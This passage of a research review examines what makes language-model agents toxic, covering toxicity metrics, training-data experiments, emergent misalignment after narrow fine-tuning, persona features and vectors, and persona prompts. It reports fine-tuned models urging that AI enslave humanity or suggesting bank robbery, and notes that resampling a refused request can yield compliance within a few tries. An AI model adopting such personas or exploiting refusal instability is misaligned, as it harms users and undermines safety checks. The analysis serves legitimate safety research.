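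The two published measures, ITRR and STRR, are also linked by their arithmetic. Coppolillo and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between them (−0.814) and concluded that some agents mainly react to toxicity while others produce it on their own. Luceri and colleagues had found correlations of about −0.86 between the equivalent measures in people and took them as a sign that the measures were valid.

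But some of this correlation results from how the two rates are defined. Toxic replies to toxic posts are the numerator of ITRR and part of the denominator of STRR, so each additional one raises ITRR and lowers STRR. Take two copies of the agent that ignores tone, each with 18 toxic replies to non-toxic posts. By chance, one writes no toxic replies to toxic posts and the other writes four. The first has an ITRR of 0 and an STRR of 1.00, and the second has an ITRR of 0.20 and an STRR of 0.82. Across a large group of such copies, differing only by chance, the correlation would be roughly −0.9.

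A correlation of −0.814 is poor evidence for reactive and spontaneous agents, though they may still exist. A fairer test would shuffle the toxic labels at random among each agent's own replies, recalculate the correlation, and repeat this many times. The original correlation would need an explanation only if it were stronger than those the shuffled data usually produce.

Even a plain comparison of two rates doesn't prove that toxic posts cause toxic replies. Agents choose what to answer, and toxic posts may be about subjects on which an agent would be hostile anyway. *Social Influence in the Concurrent Diffusion of Information and Behaviors* (2015) had the same problem with the Ice Bucket Challenge on Twitter. It called someone's participation "viral" if an account they followed had joined in first, but warned that the label did not mean the earlier participation had caused the later one.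 The term "influence-driven" doesn't establish causation either.

### Why busy agents look more toxic

Some studies classify an agent as toxic if it has ever written a toxic text. Under this definition, an agent that replies more is more likely to be classified as toxic than another agent with the same share of toxic replies. If each reply independently has a 10% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic reply in n replies is 1 − 0.9^n, which is 65% for 10 replies and over 99% for 50.

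The problem affects one of the main results in the Chirper.ai study. Coppolillo and colleagues tried to predict whether an agent had ever given a toxic reply, using only the number of toxic posts it had answered. They were right about 87% of the time. Always guessing "yes" would have been right 61% of the time, the share of agents that had given at least one toxic reply. They concluded that exposure to toxicity is highly informative.

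The number of toxic posts an agent has answered partly measures how busy the agent is, because an agent that has answered many toxic posts has usually answered many posts of every kind. The paper does not test whether this affects the result. One way to check would be to repeat the prediction using the number of *non-toxic* posts answered. If that worked nearly as well, the tone of the posts would explain little of the result.

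The researchers also plot the probability of a toxic response against the number of posts answered. It reaches 1 at about 150 posts, which they link to repeated exposure. But an agent with a constant 3% chance of toxicity per reply would have a 99% chance of at least one toxic reply by then, even if nothing influenced it. However, the curve rises higher for toxic posts than for non-toxic ones, and the number of replies cannot by itself explain that difference.

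Hashemi and Macy count an agent as toxic after a single toxic post, and find that 9,813 agents, or 31%, qualify. Their data contain about seven million posts by 32,000 agents, an average of roughly 220 each. If every agent had written that many, a toxic rate of one post in 600 would produce the 31%. They also repeat one analysis with a minimum of four toxic posts to reduce the effect of classifier errors, but agents that post more will still reach that minimum sooner.

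Agents can be compared more fairly by their toxic replies per 100 replies, or by the number of toxic replies in each agent's first 50. Rates from small samples are still unreliable. For example, one insult in three replies is weak evidence of a 33% rate.

### What a paired experiment adds

A paired experiment can estimate what an agent would have written if the post had been polite. In the paired threads of Wang and colleagues, described earlier, even the random numbers used to pick words were the same in both versions. For each pair, they calculate:

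effect = average toxicity after a hostile first responder − average toxicity after a neutral one

This avoids several of the problems with ITRR and STRR. The neutral version shows how much toxicity would have occurred anyway, so researchers don't have to decide whether any single reply was provoked. Both versions contain the same number of replies, so a difference in toxicity can't be due to more activity in one of them. The agents also don't choose which threads to join, and the formula uses the scores directly, without a threshold.

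An average rise of 0.17 might mean that every reply became slightly more toxic or that one in six became much more toxic, so Wang and colleagues also report the 95th percentile, the score that only the most toxic 5% of later messages exceed. In one set-up, the average rise was 0.168 and the 95th percentile in the hostile threads was 0.93, so at least some of the replies were openly hostile.

Pairing cancels a classifier's errors only if they are equally common in both versions of a thread, and some may not be. After an insult, a later agent might write "Calling people idiots won't settle this". Detoxify could score that reply as toxic because of the word "idiots", and the agent would have no reason to write it in the neutral thread. Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective makes this kind of mistake with people who speak out against hate. Researchers should therefore read a sample of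 the highest-scoring replies before concluding that the agents joined in the hostility.

Researchers can also use pairing to compare an agent with the real person it imitates. Nudo and colleagues had each agent answer the same tweets as that person. This shows whether the agent is more toxic than the person in the same situation, but not whether the tweet caused the toxicity.

### Hostility that one message doesn't show

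Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective misses implicit hostility partly because it receives only the text of a message and no information about the speaker, the target or what came before. It would give "Take all the time you need" the same score whether the speaker was comforting someone ill or mocking a coworker who had just missed a third deadline.

These misses distort any attempt to separate provoked from unprovoked toxicity. If one agent sneers politely and another answers with an open insult, a classifier will record a toxic reply to a non-toxic post. The second agent's STRR will rise, although it was provoked. If the insult comes first and the sneer is the reply, the classifier will record a civil answer to an insult. Safety training that removes a model's swearing but not its contempt could also make the model look less toxic than it is.

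Reading whole conversations catches more of this. For *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, researchers took the most toxic message in each conversation and judged by hand what had led to it. Their scale runs from "demanded" to "spontaneous", with three steps in between. A message is "provoked" if the earlier turns made a toxic answer likely, and "hinted" if they suggested one without making it expected. An "emotional reaction" usually expresses dissatisfaction with what the other side did, even if nothing in the earlier message was toxic. This last category would fit an agent that lashes out after a polite refusal, which STRR would count as spontaneous.

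In conversations from 2024 or earlier, the researchers found spontaneous toxicity from assistants only "in very rare cases". Hand-coding is too slow for millions of posts, and two readers may disagree about whether a message hints at something. A language model could apply the same scale to far more conversations, if the researchers published its instructions and checked a sample of its answers against those of human readers.

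## Experiments on training data and sampling

When a single model writes something toxic after a harmless prompt, or no prompt at all, the cause must be training or chance. Researchers can test the role of training by retraining the model on different text, and the role of chance by running the same prompt many times.

### Toxic text from neutral and empty prompts

The best-known test of this kind is *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), which dates from before safety training became standard. It tested five pretrained models, including OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3. The models first received only a marker for the start of a text. Each wrote 10,000 snippets of up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), and Perspective scored them.

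RealToxicityPrompts mainly measures "expected maximum toxicity", which is the highest toxicity score among 25 snippets generated from the same prompt, averaged over all prompts. It also reports how often at least one of the 25 snippets scores 0.5 or more. Both measures describe a model's worst output and rise with the number of snippets, so results based on different numbers of snippets aren't comparable. With no prompt, for example, GPT-2 has an expected maximum toxicity of 0.44 over 25 snippets and 0.65 over 100.

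Without a prompt, GPT-2 had a 33% chance of producing at least one toxic snippet in 25. Solving 1 − (1 − p)^25 = 0.33 gives a p of about 0.016, so roughly 1.6% of its individual snippets were toxic. Gehman and colleagues also scored the web pages that GPT-2 had learned from and found that 4.3% were toxic. In a public recreation of that collection, the figure was 2.1%. The comparison is rough because a page is much longer than a snippet, but the model's rate is about what we would expect if it imitated its training text.

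OpenAI tried to keep offensive material out of the collection by blocking certain Reddit forums, but at least 40,000 pages in it had been shared on r/The_Donald, which Reddit later restricted, and another 4,000 on r/WhiteRights, which Reddit banned.

For the second part of the test, the researchers took 100,000 sentences from the web, cut each in half, and had the five models continue each first half. After a toxic first half, the models had an 82% to 90% chance of writing something toxic at least once in 25 tries. After a non-toxic first half, the chance was still 44% to 60%.

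That second result is often cited as evidence that models turn toxic without provocation, but the "non-toxic" prompts were not typical harmless text. The researchers deliberately chose sentences so that half were toxic as a whole, but only about 22,000 of the first halves were toxic on their own. More than a third of the 77,000 non-toxic prompts must therefore be the openings of sentences that a person finished with something toxic. Some of the prompts that drew toxic output from every model ended with an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of", which a swear word could reasonably follow. The test with no prompt is better evidence of unprovoked toxicity.

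The researchers then continued GPT-2's pretraining on about 150,000 web pages, using toxic pages for one version and non-toxic pages for another. The table shows the chance that at least one of 25 snippets is toxic.

| Version of GPT-2 | No prompt | Non-toxic prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| More training on non-toxic pages | 9% | 23% | 59% |
| More training on toxic pages | 93% | 77% | 96% |
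| Original with a list of banned words | 27% | 43% | 81% |

With no prompt, the same calculation gives a toxicity rate of about 0.4% per snippet for the version trained on non-toxic pages and 10% for the version trained on toxic ones. Since only the training text differed between the two versions, this is strong evidence that training text causes toxic output in a raw model. Banning individual words made little difference. The version trained on toxic pages was less likely to turn toxic after a non-toxic opening than after no opening, which suggests that a civil opening can reduce toxic output even in a model with a strong tendency towards hostility.

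Models with safety training seem to do much better on ordinary questions. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) further trained four open models (models that anyone can download) on sound medical, legal or security advice. They asked each of the 12 resulting versions eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. Nine versions gave no harmful answers in 240, and the other three gave one each. The judge looked for harmful answers rather than rude ones, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2020.

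### Adding toxic text to pretraining

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing toxic text from training data makes a model less toxic. They trained versions of a small model, Olmo-1B, from scratch. They kept the amount of clean web text constant and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, which made up between 0% and 25% of the total in different versions. They then applied several methods for reducing toxicity and had each version continue 3,000 of the half-sentences from *RealToxicityPrompts*. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100.

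| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.15 | 46.08 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 31.00 | 24.84 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 28.00 | 25.78 |
| Training on preferred answers | 29.67 | 13.02 |
| Weak steering | 24.83 | 20.09 |
| Strong steering | 13.33 | 7.11 |

Before detoxification, the model trained on 4chan posts was more toxic than the one trained without them, as expected if models imitate their training data. After any of the detoxification treatments, it was less toxic than the other model. This benefit was largest when 4chan posts made up around 10% to 15% of the training data, and it shrank at higher percentages.

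Li and colleagues explain this by how models store concepts. A concept such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in the model's internal activity, and steering pushes the activity away from that direction as the model writes. If two concepts have similar directions, pushing on one disturbs the other. The researchers measure this "entanglement" as the largest overlap between a concept's direction and that of any other concept:

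E_i = max_j |v_i · v_j|

Here v_i and v_j are unit vectors, so E_i is 0 when a concept overlaps with no other and 1 when it coincides with another. In a toy model, a rare concept became less entangled as the researchers added examples of it. Simple classifiers applied to Olmo-1B's internal activity recognised toxic text slightly better when the model's training data included 4chan. Toxicity is presumably easier to train out of a model that represents it more distinctly.

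Strong steering also made both models worse at predicting ordinary text. The models are tiny by current standards, and many of the test prompts lean towards toxicity. Still, the experiment weakens the common assumption that an agent will be abusive because its training data included abuse, since later training can matter more.

Text can also affect a model without being openly hostile. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining four small models on Twitter posts. The "junk" posts were shorter than 30 tokens and had more than 500 likes, reposts and replies. The control posts were longer than 100 tokens and had no likes, reposts or replies. Each set contained about 1.2 million tokens. Every model then received the same brief instruction fine-tuning.

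One test was a multiple-choice personality questionnaire. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 2.2 out of 100 for psychopathy before the experiment and 75.7 after training on junk alone. Training on the control posts raised the score to 39.7, so about half of the increase came from further training on tweets of any kind. Scores at the doses in between were irregular, at 39.3 for 20% junk, 29.4 for 50% and 74.1 for 80%.

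The questionnaire asked the model to choose what it would do in imagined situations. Xing and colleagues did not measure whether the model insulted anyone, and a model that picks the callous option on a questionnaire may still be polite to users. Their result is a reason to test such models for toxic output, but it is weak evidence that the models produce it.

### Emergent misalignment from narrow fine-tuning

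Fine-tuning uses far less text than pretraining, but it can change a model's behaviour well outside the subject of the examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. They then asked the model about unrelated subjects and used another language model to grade its answers. They found that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour had produced malicious answers on other topics, and called this "emergent misalignment".

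*Nature* published a version of the study in January 2026. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), a press summary in Japanese, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to a chosen set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those questions. One answer from the fine-tuned model said that AI should enslave humanity, and others gave violent advice. Nature Asia's English summary adds that the effect also appeared in a coding model from Alibaba.

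Training data other than insecure code can also cause misalignment. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. All eight sets caused misalignment, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. When a user asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

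The proportion of bad training data mattered here too. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but with code it did not appear until 75% of the examples were insecure. Training on only about 120 examples of secure code removed almost all of the misalignment.

The OpenAI study counts an answer as misaligned if it shows an intent to harm or control people, or promotes illegal or unethical acts. Its 20% figure is therefore not a rate of insults, since a polite recommendation to rob a bank would count but a reply such as "What a stupid question" would not. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explicitly excludes answers that are merely rude. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) comes closer to measuring hostility. It reports an average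 toxicity score of 0.24 for the most toxic of several fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, but its benchmark of harmful behaviour includes requests for insults, such as a request for one sentence that would destroy someone's self-esteem.

The questions are also less neutral than the word "unrelated" suggests. Only 2 of the 44 in the OpenAI study are as open as "hey I feel bored". Others ask what the model would do as ruler of the world, or what the worst things about humans are. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment varies a lot from question to question. They used the model's internal activity before the harmful fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would draw bad answers. A question can therefore contribute to a malicious answer without being hostile.

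A model trained on bad code can become malicious in general, a result that experts failed to predict in a survey carried out before it was public. One explanation is that general misbehavior is easier to learn. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but that the general solution is more stable and more efficient.

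The general solution may be a character. Su and colleagues tested this by keeping the users' questions the same and changing only the personality behind the answers. Two open models became strongly misaligned after fine-tuning on answers by an "evil" character, but lost almost no general knowledge. Fine-tuning on merely wrong advice left misalignment close to zero.

That last result conflicts with other studies. The wrong advice came from the OpenAI study, where training on it had made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. Vetter and colleagues trained four open models, including one that Su and colleagues had also used, on subtly harmful advice from another source, and the models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. The studies differ in their data, training settings and grading rules, and nobody has established which difference matters. An operator who fine-tunes an agent on flawed examples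 can't yet know whether it will become malicious.

### Profanity and human writing

Fine-tuning on swearing seems a more direct way to produce a rude agent, though the evidence comes mostly from informal experiments. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, a blog post, reports that a model fine-tuned on profanity took on a different persona from one trained on insecure code. It also reports that language models acting as judges marked down answers that contained swearing, even when instructed to judge only the content, so some of the measured misalignment may just be bad language.

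Another post, *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, describes getting the effect on the first attempt by training a model on text about excrement. If that is right, the training examples can be improper without being harmful. A model might learn from them that it is playing someone who ignores social norms. Neither post reports how often insults followed neutral prompts.

The training sets described so far were all artificial, with answers written by language models. Real human writing has had a weaker effect. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written code, maths solutions and general questions and answers, some of it flawed. Misaligned answers appeared mainly in models that had also become incoherent. The rate of misaligned answers was below 1% for every dataset once those models were excluded.

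In one of their examples, a user asked how to teach a neighbour to stay off the lawn. A model trained on harmless Python functions recommended a polite request, then a sign, and then urinating on the lawn every morning as the neighbour drove to work. This odd answer reads more like a bad joke than malice, and the user's question had contained a swear word.

Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for those that most strongly activated the internal features linked to misalignment. Many of these pages were about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on cleaned-up versions of them produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and the model with that rate was incoherent 32% of the time. The researchers then had GPT-4o mini write new questions and answers based on the same pages. Training on these produced 10.4% misaligned answers, with less than 10% incoherence. When the new questions and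 answers were based on random pages instead, 4.0% of answers were misaligned.

The villainous content therefore had an effect only when it took the form of an assistant answering a user. It is unclear whether the format or the machine-written style was responsible. The result fits the idea that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the assistant's role, because a web page about a villain doesn't imply that the *assistant* is one.

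This is compatible with the results from 4chan and toxic web pages. Those experiments trained raw models on large amounts of text and scored how they continued sentences, while the fine-tuning experiments started with finished assistants and tested them for malicious answers. Abusive forum posts clearly teach a raw model to write abuse, but it is much less clear that a modest amount makes a finished assistant hostile to its users.

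### Persona features and persona vectors

Researchers have also looked inside models for the characters that fine-tuning seems to bring out. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder, a program that splits a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person would recognise, such as sarcasm. Their autoencoder had 2.1 million features, with 64 active for each token.

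To find the ones that mattered, the researchers ran GPT-4o on the 44 test questions before and after the harmful fine-tuning. They ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen and kept the top 1,000. They then turned each of these up in the *original* model to see whether it caused misaligned answers. Turning up a feature means adding its direction to the model's internal state at every token:

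h' = h + a × d

Here h is the internal state at one layer of the model, d is the feature's direction and a is the strength. A negative a turns the feature down.

Ten features stood out, and the researchers called the strongest the "toxic persona" feature. When they turned it up, GPT-4o wrote like a comically evil character. When asked to design a religion, it proposed controlling followers from childhood and called them "dumbasses". Turning the feature down made the misaligned models less misaligned. Several of the other nine features involve sarcasm, and one responds to scathing reviews.

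The researchers interpreted features by reading the passages that activated them most. For the toxic persona feature, these were mostly quotations from morally dubious people, such as wartime airmen joking about the houses they had shot at. In chats, the feature activated most on prompts that tell the assistant to play a character without rules.

Strengthening the toxic persona in the original GPT-4o made it better at predicting the wrong answers in the training sets. This helps to explain emergent misalignment, because a model can fit those examples by strengthening the persona, which also brings out the persona's other behaviors. In a separate experiment, the OpenAI researchers rewarded a reasoning model for bad answers without showing it any. Some of its written reasoning then mentioned a "bad boy" persona, which suggests that the persona was already available from earlier training.

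Vetter and colleagues found similar features in four open models. In Gemma 3 27B, a model from Google, turning up one feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. In the three models where they also tested random features, those features produced misaligned answers 0.2% of the time or less on average. The evidence linking the features to particular training text is weaker. Google and the other developers have not published their training data, so the researchers searched a public collection of web pages. The pages that activated the features were often blog posts and fan pages about fictional characters, but the search did not establish which texts created the features.

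A persona vector is a simpler tool for the same purpose. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced it in 2025 in work associated with Anthropic. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method needs only a description of a trait in ordinary language. For rudeness, a researcher prompts the model to answer the same questions rudely and then politely, and records its internal activity each time. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

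v = average activity when rude − average activity when polite

Adding v makes the model ruder, and subtracting it makes the model more polite. Researchers can also monitor activity along v to see whether a model is drifting towards rudeness.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, studied when persona vectors form. They used OLMo-3, an open model whose developers released copies saved throughout pretraining, and tested four traits, including "evil" and "impolite". The vectors already worked after 0.22% of pretraining, and they may have formed earlier, when the model was too incoherent to test. Vectors from these early copies could also steer the finished assistant. Training on polite example answers weakened the impolite vector, but the evil one weakened only with later training on preferred answers. The researchers conclude that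 later training adjusts the "volume" of a persona already formed in pretraining.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured these effects on neutral prompts, so they could make a model hostile without changing its input. The log would contain no provocation, and the same is true of a model with harmful fine-tuning. Even with a complete log, an investigator would therefore have to rerun the input or examine the model itself to tell whether an unprovoked insult was an accident or a tendency from training.

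### Temperature and repeated sampling

Rerunning a prompt or raising the temperature should reveal the role of chance. In several recent experiments, researchers have done one or both with safety-trained models, but mostly to test how reliably the models refuse harmful requests.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often models switched between refusing and complying when the same request was repeated with different random numbers. The rate was 7.8% at a temperature of 0 and 19.4% at a temperature of 1. At 0, the software should always pick the top-ranked word, so the remaining switches probably come from small differences in how computers do the calculation.

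Among the combinations of prompt and model that ever led to compliance, an attacker would typically need two tries, and five tries were enough for 69% of them. The risk was concentrated in borderline requests, where a refusal and a harmful answer were both likely.

Other studies had similar findings. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that failures became more common at higher temperatures but still occurred at low ones. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), models that all scored well on a standard one-off test differed more when the researchers repeated the prompts. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) ran the same safety test five times at a temperature of 0.7 and found that models' results generally varied more after fine-tuning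 than before.

*SafeChain* (2025) tested models that reason in writing before they answer. As the temperature rose to 1.2, the safety score of a small DeepSeek model fell from 30% to below 20%. Changing the cut-offs that discard unlikely words had no significant effect. This is some evidence against the idea that such failures start with an unlikely word chosen by chance, because stricter cut-offs should then prevent many of them.

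These percentages don't carry over to insults. A model that receives a borderline request may be almost equally likely to give either of two answers, so a small change in temperature can change which one it gives. After a neutral prompt such as "What time does the library close?", an insult is normally far less likely than a polite answer. None of these studies tests what temperature does in that case, and few others have directly tested how it affects toxicity after neutral prompts.

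One reason may be the size of the test. If a model gives n answers and none are toxic, a researcher can say with 95% confidence only that its toxicity rate is below about 3/n. For 240 answers, that limit is 1.2%. Showing that a model insults people less than once in ten million replies would take about 30 million answers with no insults. If a classifier wrongly flagged 2% of them, someone would have to check 600,000 answers.

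Even a test of that size would cover only single answers. The snippets in *RealToxicityPrompts* are at most 20 tokens long, and in all these experiments the model starts afresh each time. An agent continues from its own earlier output. Suppose an agent has a one in 10,000 chance of insulting someone after a civil exchange, but a one in ten chance once its record contains an insult of its own. Tests with neutral prompts would measure only the smaller figure. In use, the agent would have about a 10% chance of insulting someone at least once in its first 1,000 civil exchanges. After that first insult, it would be 1,000 times as likely to produce another for as long as the first stayed in its record.

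## Experiments on persona prompts

A persona prompt can change what a model writes without any retraining, which makes its effect fairly easy to test. Researchers change only the description of who the model is, then compare its replies to the same request.

The persona descriptions differ in how openly they encourage hostility. A hostile persona includes an instruction to be nasty, or at least permission. A combative persona has traits that may lead to hostility, such as a quick temper or a refusal to back down. A neutral persona, such as a 40-year-old nurse who likes cycling, has no such instruction, permission or traits.

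### Hostile personas

*Toxicity in ChatGPT* (Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, 90 personas. Most were historical figures, and others were descriptions such as "a bad person". The model then had to say something about more than 100 subjects, including countries, religions and professions. Its average toxicity score on Perspective was 0.11 with no persona, 0.06 as "a good person", 0.14 as "a normal person" and 0.62 as "a bad person".

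Most of the requests were provocative because they asked the model to "say something bad about" the subject. Each score was also the highest of five attempts. The average score was 0.28 for "say something bad about" and 0.17 for a plain "say something about". More than 8% of the answers to the plain request still scored above 0.5, so the wording doesn't explain all of the toxicity.

The persona also affected refusals. When asked for something toxic, the model complied 13% of the time with no persona and 96% of the time as "a bad person". A famous name could be enough to raise toxicity, and the model was about three times as toxic as usual when playing the boxer Muhammad Ali. Deshpande and colleagues asked an older OpenAI model how likely each persona was to be "bad", and its answers correlated strongly (0.7) with how toxic the persona was. This fits the idea that a model plays a character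 as it understands them, including traits that the prompt leaves out.

Later work shows how much toxic output depends on whether the instructions permit it. In *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*, Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti (2025) used an "uncensored" version of the open model SOLAR-10B. They wrote 30 profiles of social media users, each with an age, an income, a political leaning and levels of five personality traits, and tested them with three sets of instructions. The table shows how often the posts and comments scored above 0.6 on Perspective.

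| Instructions given with the profile | Toxic posts and comments |
|---|---|
| No mention of toxic language | 0.03% |
| Decide whether to use toxic language, based on personality and context | 8.12% |
| Toxic language is allowed | 27.43% |

None of these instructions ordered the agent to insult anyone, but permission alone made more than a quarter of its output toxic. The instructions also differed in whether the agent chose its own topic, which may explain some of the gap. Still, the result in the first row is surprising for an uncensored model, because some of the profiles included the line "Agreeableness: very low".

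Operators can also adjust how hostile an agent is. In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) used a different uncensored model to simulate a technology forum on Voat, a site similar to Reddit. They assigned each agent one of three toxicity levels: "absolutely no", "no" or "moderately". In all 30 runs, agents with a higher level wrote more toxic text on average.

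### Personality traits

The clearest test of combative personas uses HEXACO, a psychological model of personality with six traits. In *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) prompted three language models to behave like someone with a high or low score on one trait at a time. They first gave the models a personality questionnaire to check that the prompts worked. Each model then continued about 3,000 ordinary text openings and 1,199 openings from the hardest part of *RealToxicityPrompts*, at a temperature of 0.

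Agreeableness had the largest effect on toxicity. In HEXACO, people with low agreeableness are quick to anger, stubborn and critical of others. The table gives average Perspective scores, multiplied by 100.

| Openings | Persona | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Ordinary | High agreeableness | 2.2 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Ordinary | Low agreeableness | 4.5 | 15.3 | 10.1 |
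| Hard | None | 13.2 | 21.2 | 26.1 |
| Hard | High agreeableness | 6.4 | 9.1 | 10.6 |
| Hard | Low agreeableness | 33.0 | 31.8 | 36.7 |

In one example, GPT-4o mini had to finish a sentence about people who call the speaker out. It called such a person a candidate for a "witty comeback trophy" when it had no persona, and an "absolute fool" when it had a persona with low agreeableness.

On the ordinary openings, which are the most relevant to unprovoked toxicity, the disagreeable persona multiplied the average score by almost five for Llama but by less than two for GPT-4o mini. The same description can be fairly safe with one model and much less safe with another. Even Llama's average was only 0.153 on a scale from 0 to 1, though a minority of its answers could still have been openly hostile.

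An unpleasant persona can make a model less toxic. Low honesty-humility, which describes someone insincere and manipulative, reduced toxicity on the hard openings in all three models, because the models flattered people extravagantly even when the opening was aggressive. Most of the other traits, whether high or low, also reduced toxicity on these openings, so a model without a persona is not necessarily at its most polite.

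These results seem to conflict with the 0.03% that Fidone and colleagues found when they gave a model personality traits without mentioning toxic language, but the experiments were set up differently. Wang and colleagues tested one trait at a time and based their prompts on descriptions of how people with that trait behave. In Fidone and colleagues' experiment, low agreeableness was one line in a long profile, many profiles didn't include it, and only text above a fixed threshold counted. Plausibly, a trait makes a model hostile when the prompt describes the behaviour that goes with it, and has little effect when it is just a label in a list. Nobody has tested this directly by putting the same trait into both formats.

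### Agents modelled on real people

An operator can also define a persona by example. Nudo and colleagues compared this with using only a description, in an experiment on imitating real X users. They used tweets about the 2024 US presidential election and six models, two each from Google, Mistral and DeepSeek. Each agent wrote a reply of at most 100 characters to a tweet that the real user had also answered.

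The bare prompt gave the user's political leaning as a number from −1 for the left to 1 for the right. The detailed prompt left out the leaning but included 30 of the user's tweets. About 5% of the real users' replies scored above 0.6 for toxicity on Perspective. With the bare prompt, only a small fraction of each of the six models' replies were toxic. With the detailed prompt, toxicity rose, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 exceeded the human rate.

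The researchers also ranked each reply by toxicity against the 30 tweets in its prompt:

P(t) = (number of the 30 tweets with a toxicity score of t or less) / 30

Here t is the toxicity score of the agent's reply. If the reply were just another tweet in the user's usual style, every rank would be about equally likely, and the reply would be more toxic than all 30 tweets about once in 31 times. The ranks for Google's models were spread fairly evenly, except for a sharp peak at the top. These agents often imitated the user's normal range, but they matched or exceeded the user's most toxic tweet far more often than a faithful imitation would. Replies from the larger Mistral and DeepSeek models instead generally leaned towards the more toxic end of the user's range.

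Nudo and colleagues call this pattern "generative exaggeration". They argue that the model exaggerates a person's most noticeable traits, producing a caricature. They also found it in other features of the tweets. DeepSeek's agents used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as real users did, and some campaign hashtags 10 to 15 times as often. When DeepSeek imitated politically neutral users, 71% of its replies were neutral with the bare description but only 13% with the sample tweets.

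Their explanation is that slogans, labels and polarising phrases are good predictors of the text around them. A model trained to predict text therefore learns to give these phrases extra weight, and when given a partisan's tweets, it reproduces the most strident parts. Insults also stand out in a person's writing, so an agent imitating someone who is occasionally rude could be rude often.

The exaggeration is well documented, but the experiment does not test this explanation for it, which would require comparing models trained in different ways. A simpler possible explanation is that the agent mirrors the tone of the 30 tweets it has just read, some of which are toxic. The researchers also suggest that the extra context weakens the models' safety training. Replacing a user's toxic tweets with civil ones by the same person could separate these explanations. An agent that was mirroring tone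 would become polite, whereas one that was caricaturing an angry partisan might stay toxic.

The ranking also has a weakness, because people may be ruder when they reply to a political opponent than in their other tweets. If so, even a perfect imitation would rank high against the 30 examples. Ranking the user's own reply to the same tweet would give a fairer benchmark.

Other simulations give the idea mixed support. Fidone and colleagues found that agreeableness and toxicity had a correlation of −0.32 among their agents and −0.18 among real Reddit users, which looks as if the agents exaggerated the link. But they had instructed the agents to base toxic language on personality, so the stronger link is partly a result of the instructions. In the Voat simulation, the agents' opening posts were almost four times as toxic as real ones, but their comments were about 15% less toxic. Tomašević and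 colleagues attribute the toxicity of the opening posts to the personas, the prompts for those posts and the links that agents had to share.

Examples also don't reliably teach an agent *when* a person would be hostile. Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2026), in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, had a small Llama model imitate people who reply to politicians on X. When the prompt contained examples of the person's past replies, the offensiveness of the model's English replies correlated with that of the real replies at 0.38. Fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.57. In German, the correlations were 0.14 and 0.28. An agent can therefore match someone's overall rate of insults while insulting people whom the real person would have answered politely.

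### Neutral personas and models without one

Tomašević and colleagues tested whether personas cause much of the toxicity by giving agents neutral personas in a separate ten-day version of their forum. This cut average toxicity by 46.7% and the share of posts and comments with toxicity scores above 0.5 by 51.5%. Removing only the agents' politics, which were all right of centre, made little difference. Changing the sampling temperature had only weak effects.

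About half the toxicity therefore remained. The setting was hardly neutral, since the model was uncensored and the agents were still discussing links taken from a forum whose users were often hostile. The result does show that a neutral persona does not guarantee polite output when the model and its setting make toxicity more likely.

Safety-trained models with little or no persona seem to be less toxic than people, at least on social media. Nudo and colleagues' agents with minimal personas had a toxicity rate below the 5% found in people, even though they were discussing an election and had a political leaning. Because they had that leaning, the result doesn't show how a model behaves with no persona.

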